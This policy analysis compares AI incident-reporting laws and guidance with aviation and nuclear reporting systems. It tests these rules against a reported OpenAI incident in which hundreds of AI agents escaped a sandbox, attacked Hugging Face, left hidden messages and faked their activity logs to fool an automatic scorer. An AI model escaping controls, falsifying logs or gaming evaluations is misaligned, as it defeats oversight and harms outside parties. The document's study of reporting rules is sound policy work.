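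Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Authorities must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information in the reports they receive.

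"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. They run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
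- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

The developer must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is a sensible way to handle first accounts that turn out to be wrong, and none of the three American states has an equivalent. The five-day category also covers cybersecurity breaches, which the definition in the Act does not mention. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, while Meta declined to.

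Article 73 separately covers "high-risk" systems, which are AI products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education or medical devices. Their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. Even after that, it would rarely apply to an experiment inside a frontier developer.

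### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Unlike the American states, China already requires AI providers to report some cases in which they enforce a constraint. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. A provider that catches a user using the service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the user, and report that too. However, "illegal content" in China includes political speech, so the measures serve censorship and policing at least as much as safety. China also has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, with deadlines as short as one hour for operators of critical infrastructure.

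South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks, operate a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act does not set a deadline for reporting individual incidents.

The United Kingdom has no statute that requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. Companies there must tell the data protection regulator about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, whether or not an AI model caused the breach.

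### The White House statement

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires reporting of AI incidents. The closest substitute is a statement of 9 October 2026, in which the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. A Polish news report, RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, quotes the task force calling this "not optional" and a critical national security duty. Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also reports the task force's warning that failures to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

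The statement is strongly worded but has no evident legal force. A federal body needs authority from Congress to bind private companies, and it normally exercises that authority through a formal regulation, not a press statement. RMF24 notes that the task force named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays coverage by Anadolu Agency and Axios, adds that the task force did not say how compliance would be checked.

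The task force started work on a procedure only afterwards. According to Hoefer, it gave that job to Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, at its first formal meeting on 15 October. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House's plan for "early warnings and systemized notifications" about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its trained refusals, so this process would cover some tests of a constraint even if no harm followed. It would be much broader in scope than any state law. However, the White House says that new laws or rules were not discussed at the meeting.

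The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day recommends that developers decide in advance on criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and open a channel for outsiders to report them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in this new category the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control incident need not involve hacking; an agent making an unauthorised payment would qualify.

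On 17 October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said in a television interview that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the President, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation on 4 October.

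Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord that six companies had signed at the White House in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as calling this accord "nonbinding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates for outside auditors, board committees and internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", but none for incident reporting. A developer that ignored the October statement would therefore risk the administration's anger but not a fine. That may still be a considerable incentive while the administration is deciding how to regulate the industry.

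Voluntary federal guidance could become binding through state law. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet that document's standards. New York has a similar provision but also requires a copy of each report. The engrossed Illinois bill adds the condition that the federal document must require independent audits, which purely voluntary guidance would not satisfy.

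### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told a state legislative hearing that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is clearly right for three of the four clauses.

The weights clause doesn't apply because it requires an injury, and nobody was injured. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply for the same reason, although OpenAI had arguably lost control of about 700 agents. The catastrophe clause partly fits, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the causes the act lists. But the harm was far too small, since no published account suggests damage anywhere near a billion dollars.

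The deception clause is harder, and here the timing of Snow's answer matters. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, which gave a much fuller picture of how the agents had behaved. Agents had left each other hidden messages and, as Mission Local summarises the investigators' findings, faked parts of their own activity logs. Each condition in the clause needs a separate answer:

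- **Did the agents use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?** Faking a log is certainly deceptive. However, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were preoccupied with the automatic scorer. OpenAI could argue that they meant to fool a piece of test software and not the company.
- **Did they do so to subvert its controls or monitoring?** They left the sandbox, which was a control. Whether the false logs helped them to do so, or to avoid discovery, is less clear.
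- **Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?** Probably not. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure their ability to attack computer systems, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is.
- **Did their conduct demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** This is the real crux. Hundreds of agents cooperated to break into an outside company, and a model that can do that might do much worse to a hospital or a power grid. On the other hand, they were looking for clues about a test, and the danger of mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage has to be "foreseeable and material".

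A lawyer could reasonably argue either side of the last question, so Snow's conclusion is defensible but less obvious from the text than he suggests. The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and it would be a good answer about the theft of a customer list, but it does not address whether OpenAI's own models deceived the company.

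At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. With thresholds this high, an absence of reports could mean that developers have had nothing to report or that they are ignoring the law. The emergency office would struggle to tell which, because the developer first judges whether an event qualifies.

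Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act provides for a yearly review, but only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law applies to. The Legislature would have to amend the act without prompting from the review to change which events those companies must report. New York and Illinois instead ask the agencies that receive reports to recommend changes to any part of their laws.

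Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. As the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, he has an interest in being proved right, but the bill's text supports him. The agents acted on their own initiative and OpenAI's controls failed, so the only open question is whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That test is easier to meet than SB 53's, which also requires deception. New York's original definition would probably have covered the attack for the same reasons.

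Even SB 1047's 72-hour limit would have made little practical difference to the reporting of the attack itself, since OpenAI published the incident one day after recognising it. If OpenAI had judged that an earlier warning, the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, met SB 1047's definition, its report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of the warnings at the time, and a duty to report does not prevent that kind of misjudgement.

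In the EU, the wording of the AI Act may not cover the attack, since nobody died, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the theft of code was probably not serious harm to property. Whether the attack violated fundamental rights obligations would depend on whether the internal data included personal information. Under the Code, however, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due five days after 20 July. OpenAI could object that the Act excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market, and that most of the agents ran on a model it never meant to release. That objection does not apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, so a cautious signatory would have filed the report.

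Under the federal guidance, the attack was a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed, and these actions compromised the limits OpenAI had set. This definition fits the attack better than the others do, but companies don't have to follow the guidance.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Maximum penalty | Hugging Face attack |
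|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Weights breach or loss of control with injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No access to reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation | Not reportable, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause |
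| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office within the Department of Financial Services | No access to reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same arguments, but not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No access to reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million | Same arguments, but not yet in force |
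| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; rights violations; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential information protected | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Doubtful under the Act, probably reportable under the Code |
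| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | Confidential information protected | Set by each member state | Not a high-risk system |
| White House statement, October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Procedure still in preparation | Not specified | None stated | Happened before the statement |
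| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Government and affected parties | Publication is a separate, voluntary step | None | A control incident |

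## How does aviation report errors and near misses?

Aviation authorities ask for reports much earlier than American state AI laws, which mostly require them only after an injury or an enormous loss. The authorities collect these reports through separate channels. Aircraft operators must immediately notify an accident investigator of any serious event on a fixed list, while pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report smaller mistakes in confidence to an agency that has no power to punish them.

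The channels are separate because people have different reasons to use them. An engine fire is hard to hide, so a legal duty to report it works reasonably well. But a pilot who misheard an instruction and corrected the error in time may be the only person who knows about it, and is unlikely to report it to an official who could suspend their licence.

### Events that operators must report

In the United States, mandatory reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. An operator must notify it immediately of any accident in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, an online edition of the federal rules, also requires immediate notice of many events in which nobody is hurt, such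 as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, or an airliner landing on the wrong runway. Operators must also report damage of more than $25,000 to property other than the aircraft, whereas the property damage threshold in California's SB 53 is $1 billion.

Some entries concern the loss of a backup. If hydraulic failures leave a large aircraft with only one working system to move its control surfaces, the operator must report this even if the flight lands normally.

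Another entry comes close to requiring operators to report when a safeguard acts. Airliners carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells the pilots to climb or descend. The NTSB (2010) made these alerts reportable only when the aircraft is on an instrument flight plan and obeying the alert was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. Operators therefore report the occasions when the safeguard probably prevented a disaster, but need not report routine alerts.

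The operator must also preserve wreckage, recordings and internal documents about the event until the investigators take custody of them or release them. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a duty to keep an agent's logs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers any safety-related event that endangers someone or could do so "if not corrected or addressed". It requires individuals, including captains, mechanics, controllers and people who design or modify aircraft, to report events that may pose a significant risk. They have 72 hours to tell their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, normally, final results within three months. A voluntary system collects reports of events that the mandatory one does not capture.

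### Investigation without blame

Serious events also lead to an investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The country where an accident happened normally investigates it. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, the investigating authority must be independent of the country's aviation authorities. It produces a factual preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish a final report within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, the investigating authority publishes an interim statement on each anniversary of the event.

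Accident investigators need independence from the regulator because the regulator's own decisions may have contributed to the accident. Governments do not always respect this independence. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO decided to update Annex 13 after accidents linked to suspected deliberate interference raised doubts about whether investigators could work freely. Accident investigators still have a much stronger position than METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI, where the company set the terms.

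The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the rule that investigators do not "apportion blame or liability". The EU applies a similar principle, called "just culture", to occurrence reports. Staff should not face punishment for actions that match their experience and training, but the principle does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

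A mechanic who misreads a worn label has probably made an honest error, but one who signs for an inspection that never took place has not. Many cases fall in between. Five years after the regulation entered into force, a European Commission review found that organisations were submitting more reports, and more complete ones, but that just culture had been difficult to apply. National criminal law can also override the protection, and injured third parties can still sue.

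### TWA Flight 514

America's confidential reporting system grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud as it approached Dulles Airport near Washington. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died.

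Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. A national system might not have saved Flight 514, because someone would still have had to recognise the danger, issue a warning and get TWA's pilots to read it, but six weeks was probably enough time to do that.

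The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It then concluded that it would receive more reports if another organisation collected them, and gave the job to the space agency NASA, which neither licenses pilots nor punishes them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976. NASA says the system's analysts and managers are not allowed to hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

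### How a confidential report works

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes a typical case in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay on a proposed similar system for AI. A controller told him to remain clear of some busy airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. He thought he had permission to enter and briefly flew through a corner of it. Nothing else happened, and he filed a report.

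FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens in such a case:

1. The pilot sends NASA a written account. To qualify for protection, the pilot must do so within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she noticed it or should have noticed it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they send an alert without identifying details to the FAA or another organisation that can fix it.
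3. An analyst may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then deletes everything that could identify the people involved, returns the top strip of the form to the pilot as a dated receipt, and destroys the original.
4. NASA adds the most useful reports to a public database and retells some of them in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*.
5. If the FAA hears of the violation from another source, it can still open a case and find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot then shows the receipt, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets its conditions.

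The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The pilot must also have filed the report on time, and the FAA must have found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA for the report, so the waiver matters only when the FAA has evidence from another source.

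Reports of crimes and accidents have no protection. NASA forwards them with the names still attached, sending crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA. If a pilot reports a deliberate violation that is not a crime, NASA keeps the report confidential, but the waiver does not apply, and the pilot can face a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation by other means.

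Most reports now reach NASA indirectly. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines and other partners from their internal systems. Individual employees still write the reports, so the system mainly collects what front-line staff saw and did. It is less likely to reveal decisions that managers made in meetings.

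### Permitted exceptions

Aviation regulators also keep track of occasions when an operator may relax a safety rule, usually through records and approvals instead of incident reports.

Airliners often fly with something out of order. A minimum equipment list, which the FAA approves for the operator, sets out which items may be broken, under what conditions and for how long. If the weather radar fails, for example, the list might allow flights only where the forecast shows no thunderstorms. A mechanic records the fault in the aircraft's log and labels the equipment, so the next crew knows about it. Many items have a repair deadline of three, ten or 120 days. The operator does not report each fault to the FAA, but inspectors can examine the log.

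An operator that needs to deviate from a rule for longer can petition the FAA for an exemption. It must explain how it will keep flights as safe as they would be under the rule, or why the exemption would not reduce safety. The FAA generally publishes a summary of the petition for comment and puts its decision in a public file.

In an emergency, a pilot may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask for a written explanation afterwards. The captain of a scheduled airline flight must send one without being asked, within ten days of returning to home base. This stricter duty makes sense because the FAA could not approve the exception in advance, unlike the exceptions in a minimum equipment list.

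### The Boeing 737 MAX

These procedures work only if the regulator learns that a limit has changed. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing did not fully disclose changes to MCAS, a control function that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. As first designed, MCAS could act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum to about 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

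In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements about this change. The group left MCAS out of its final report, and manuals and training materials for American airlines did not mention it either. (A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.)

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators later found that the crew's log entry left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure the crew had used. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault, and all 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March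 2019, killing 157 people.

As with Flight 514, one crew had survived the problem that killed the next. A fuller log entry would have helped the mechanics and perhaps the second crew. But the first crew did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not have named the cause even in a careful account. Incident reporting was a poor substitute for disclosing the design change, which was made two years before the first incident. In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

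### What fifty years of reports can prove

NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports since 1976. It received about 400 a month at first and says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although its count for February 2026 was 8,846. Processing the reports costs roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 per report at the volume NASA expects.

The best evidence that the system works comes from specific repairs prompted by its alerts. In 2023, after one of NASA's alerts, a representative of Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to act on them, and some need no lasting repair. NASA also says its reports contributed to larger changes, including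 the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA is judging its own programme, however, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

The reports cannot measure how often errors happen. People choose whether to file, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify what they write. The FAA adds that some people never hear of the system, that motivation differs between professions, and that some reporters want to reduce their own culpability. It advises against using the data for "distributions or trends". For example, NASA's yearly total fell by 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall does not show that flying became safer by that amount.

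A decline in reports can be ambiguous even in normal times. In a separate reporting programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The foundation thought safety might have improved, but also that employees might have stopped taking part. AIN considers the second explanation more likely, because other programmes were still receiving many reports.

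NASA once tried to measure trends by surveying pilots. *Aviation Safety* (2009), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the project's design appropriate but reported that sampling and other issues complicated the analysis. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, describes a later review that advised against using the results to measure rates or trends. Surveying a random sample estimates a rate better than counting voluntary reports does, but the NASA project showed that such a survey is hard to do well.

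Reporting explains at most part of the large fall in airline accidents since the 1970s. The crash of Flight 514 also led the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly addresses that kind of accident. Engines, simulators, radar and collision-avoidance equipment improved during the same decades. In 2014, European lawmakers observed that the rate of fatal accidents had remained "fairly constant" for ten years, even though an EU directive on occurrence reporting dated from 2003. This is a reason to doubt that more reporting automatically means fewer crashes, although it doesn't show that reporting failed, because the rate might otherwise have risen.

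### Conditions that AI lacks

A reader commenting on Accascina's essay points out that air traffic controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft go astray whether or not the pilot files a report. This may be the most important difference between aviation and AI. A pilot who keeps quiet might be caught anyway, which makes the FAA's waiver valuable. An AI developer can be the only party with a record of what its agent did, as Anthropic was for its models' break-ins. A promise of leniency gives a developer little reason to report if silence carries little risk.

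The FAA also bargains with individuals over licences that it controls. AI engineers have no comparable licence, and they are more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. The employer may fear lawsuits and angry customers, and a regulator cannot simply promise to prevent either. A useful promise of protection to an AI company would have to cover more than the regulator's own penalties. It would also be harder to justify to the public than forgiving a pilot who misheard a radio call.

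Reports are also easier to anonymize in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft under the same procedures, so NASA can remove the names from a report without losing the lesson. AI reports are much harder to anonymize because there are so few frontier developers.

Finally, a pilot usually knows what should have happened. Flying 500 feet below the assigned altitude, for example, is plainly an error. Developers have no equally settled standard for an agent that finds an unexpected way to finish a task. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, while developers may replace a model within months. Lessons about a particular model's behavior may therefore be out of date by the time anyone publishes them, though lessons about weak test environments should outlast any one model.

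## How does nuclear power report tests, shutdowns and exceptions?

American nuclear power plants must report many events in which the safeguards worked and nobody was in danger. Pilots can choose whether to report small mistakes to NASA, but a reactor's operator must phone the regulator within hours of an automatic shutdown. The operator must also report when a test shows that a safety system would have failed, and when staff depart from a licence limit in an emergency. The law has required constraint-based reporting in the nuclear industry for more than 40 years, while for AI it is still mostly a proposal.

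The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down.

### Limits in the licence

Every reactor licence includes technical specifications, which set the limits within which the plant may run. The company that runs the plant proposes them, but the NRC has to approve them. Under section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations, they include three kinds of requirement that matter for reporting:

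- Safety limits are bounds on quantities such as pressure and temperature, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. An operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down and needs the NRC's permission to restart it.
- Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment that must be in working order. If the plant falls below the minimum, the operator must shut down or follow a permitted remedy.
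- Surveillance requirements are the tests and inspections that confirm that the plant meets the other limits.

For example, a reactor typically has two emergency diesel generators to power the cooling pumps if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The operator tests each one about once a month by starting it. If one is broken, a common limit gives the operator 72 hours to repair it before the reactor must shut down. Limits this specific usually make it easy to tell whether an operator has complied. A frontier developer, by contrast, writes its own safety framework and can change it without a regulator's approval.

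### When a test finds a fault

Suppose the monthly test shows that one of the two generators will not start. The operator does not have to report this fault alone, because section 50.72, the rule on telephone notices, exempts the failure of an individual component if other equipment in the same system could have done its job, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. If neither generator would have started, the plant could have lost its emergency power, and the operator must call the NRC within eight hours. The operator must also submit a written report within 60 days under section 50.73, according to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*.

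Suppose instead that only one generator failed, but mechanics find that it had been broken since a botched repair three weeks earlier. The plant had therefore run in this condition for longer than the three days its licence allows. The operator must report this in writing, even though nobody knew at the time and the other generator worked throughout. The duty covers events up to three years before their discovery. A similar rule for AI would have covered the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic discovered in August.

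The written-report rule also has exceptions for minor breaches. An operator that performs a required test late does not have to report the delay if the equipment then passes. Breaches of purely administrative specifications are also exempt. A more questionable exception covers old breaches that an operator discovers after the NRC has revised the specification. The operator does not have to report the condition as a breach if the revised specification would have allowed it, so loosening a limit can leave earlier violations unreported.

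### When a safeguard acts

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and power. If one passes a set point, the system inserts control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. If it happens while the reactor is running, the operator must notify the NRC within four hours and send a written report within 60 days.

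The operator must report a trip to the NRC even if there was no real danger, such as when a faulty sensor trips a healthy reactor. This makes sense because a sudden shutdown puts stress on the plant and the sensor needs repair. The rule is more lenient for other safety systems, such as emergency feedwater pumps. If a valid signal starts one of these systems, the operator must phone the NRC within eight hours. If the signal was false, the operator can generally phone within 60 days instead of writing a report.

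The four-hour rule covers events that caused the emergency core cooling system to inject water and events that "should have resulted" in an injection, so operators must also report to the NRC when this safeguard fails to act.

When the technical specifications require a shutdown, for example because a generator is still broken after 72 hours, the operator must call the regulator within four hours of starting the shutdown. A written report is due only if the operator completes the shutdown. If mechanics repair the generator before then, the call may be the only report required.

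Both rules exempt a safeguard's action if it results from, and is part of, "a pre-planned sequence during testing or reactor operation". For example, operators don't have to report tripping a reactor on purpose as the last step of a planned shutdown. But if a technician testing a sensor disconnects the wrong cable and trips the reactor, the operator must report the trip, because it was not part of the planned test. The exemption covers only safeguards that act. If a planned test reveals that a whole safety system would have failed, the operator must report the failure, because the clause on lost safety functions has no exemption for testing. For borderline cases, operators can consult the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a manual on both rules now in its third revision. An AI law could similarly distinguish between planned and unplanned results of evaluations.

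### Telephone calls and written reports

According to NRC training material, these reports are meant to help with emergency response and to feed operating experience back into the plants. The telephone call mainly serves the first purpose and the written report the second.

While an event is under way, the operator must tell the NRC if conditions worsen. It must also immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This requirement is unusual because engineers must report the behavior before they can explain it. A similar rule might have been useful at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

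The written report, called a licensee event report, must be detailed enough for an engineer who has never visited the plant to understand what happened. It must describe how staff discovered each equipment failure or human error and give the cause, if known. The operator must also assess what other equipment could have done the same job, list planned corrections and mention any similar events it knows of at the same plant. California's form for AI incidents requires much less information.

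The NRC publishes these reports with the plant's name. It does not need NASA's elaborate procedure for removing identities, because the duty to report falls on a company, which cannot avoid it by staying anonymous. This precedent is encouraging for AI, where anonymity would be hard to protect. But nuclear operators accept publicity as a condition of a licence they need to operate, and no frontier developer needs such a licence.

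The NRC expects 563 telephone reports a year from reactors, fuel plants and users of radioactive material, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, a summary of an official notice. The NRC estimates that these calls take 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each. This does not include the written reports, which take far more work.

Even so, the industry has long argued that some of the reporting is unnecessary, and the NRC has partly agreed. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back the reporting of events "of little or no safety significance" and extended the deadline for written reports from 30 days to 60.

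In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to remove the telephone notices for non-emergency events (Nuclear News, *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements*, 2021). Several industry commenters told the NRC (2021) that they learned mainly from the written reports. They have an interest in making fewer calls, but their claim is plausible because a hurried call contains little analysis. Even so, the regulator may need early warning in case an event gets worse.

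The NRC is now reconsidering these notices as part of a wider overhaul. In September, it proposed changes that include an update to non-emergency reporting (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It planned to issue the final rule in March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). However, the NRC kept an immediate notification requirement in Part 53, its new licensing framework for reactors of any design (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*).

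### Changes and departures from limits

An operator can change its plant or depart from a limit in several ways, which differ in who decides and how soon the NRC finds out.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | What the NRC receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under section 50.59 | The change meets none of eight criteria and leaves the technical specifications alone | The operator | A summary at least every 24 months |
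| Licence amendment | The change meets one of the criteria or alters a technical specification | The NRC | An application before the change |
| Enforcement discretion | Obeying a limit would cause an unnecessary shutdown or another undesirable result | The NRC | A request before the operator exceeds the limit |
| Emergency departure under section 50.54(x) | Safety requires immediate action, and no permitted action would clearly protect the public as well | A licensed senior operator at the plant | A call within one hour and a written report within 60 days |

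Section 50.59 covers changes to the plant or its procedures, as well as tests and experiments that the plant's safety analysis does not describe. Engineers first screen a proposal to see whether it could harm a function the safety analysis relies on. If it could, they evaluate it in writing against the eight criteria. Four concern whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two concern new types of accident and malfunctions with a new result. The last two concern the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and the safety analysis's calculation methods.

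Replacing a pump with an equivalent from another manufacturer would probably pass the initial screen. Replacing two old control circuits with digital ones that run the same software might not pass the evaluation, because a single programming error could disable both at once. If it didn't pass, the operator would need a licence amendment. The NRC publishes applications for amendments, and the public can comment or ask for a hearing.

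This procedure lets the NRC concentrate on the changes that matter most, and some proposals for reporting relaxed AI safeguards could use a similar screen. The procedure's weakness is that the operator does the screening, so an engineer who wrongly concludes that a change is harmless will not ask for permission. The NRC may then learn of the mistake only from an inspector or a later failure.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let operators use more of their own risk calculations in these evaluations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that an operator could cite the estimated frequency of core damage, safety margins and backup protections to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk. The NRC says this would supplement the existing analysis, not replace it. The proposal would probably reduce the number of applications, but it would also make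 the screen depend more on the quality of each plant's risk model. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the agency planned to issue the final rule in February 2027.

Enforcement discretion is for short delays. If a generator will take 80 hours to repair but the plant must shut down after 72, the operator can ask the NRC not to enforce the limit for the remaining eight hours, because a shutdown carries some risk of its own. The NRC can refuse. In May 2026, it was renewing its approval to collect the paperwork for such requests, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026).

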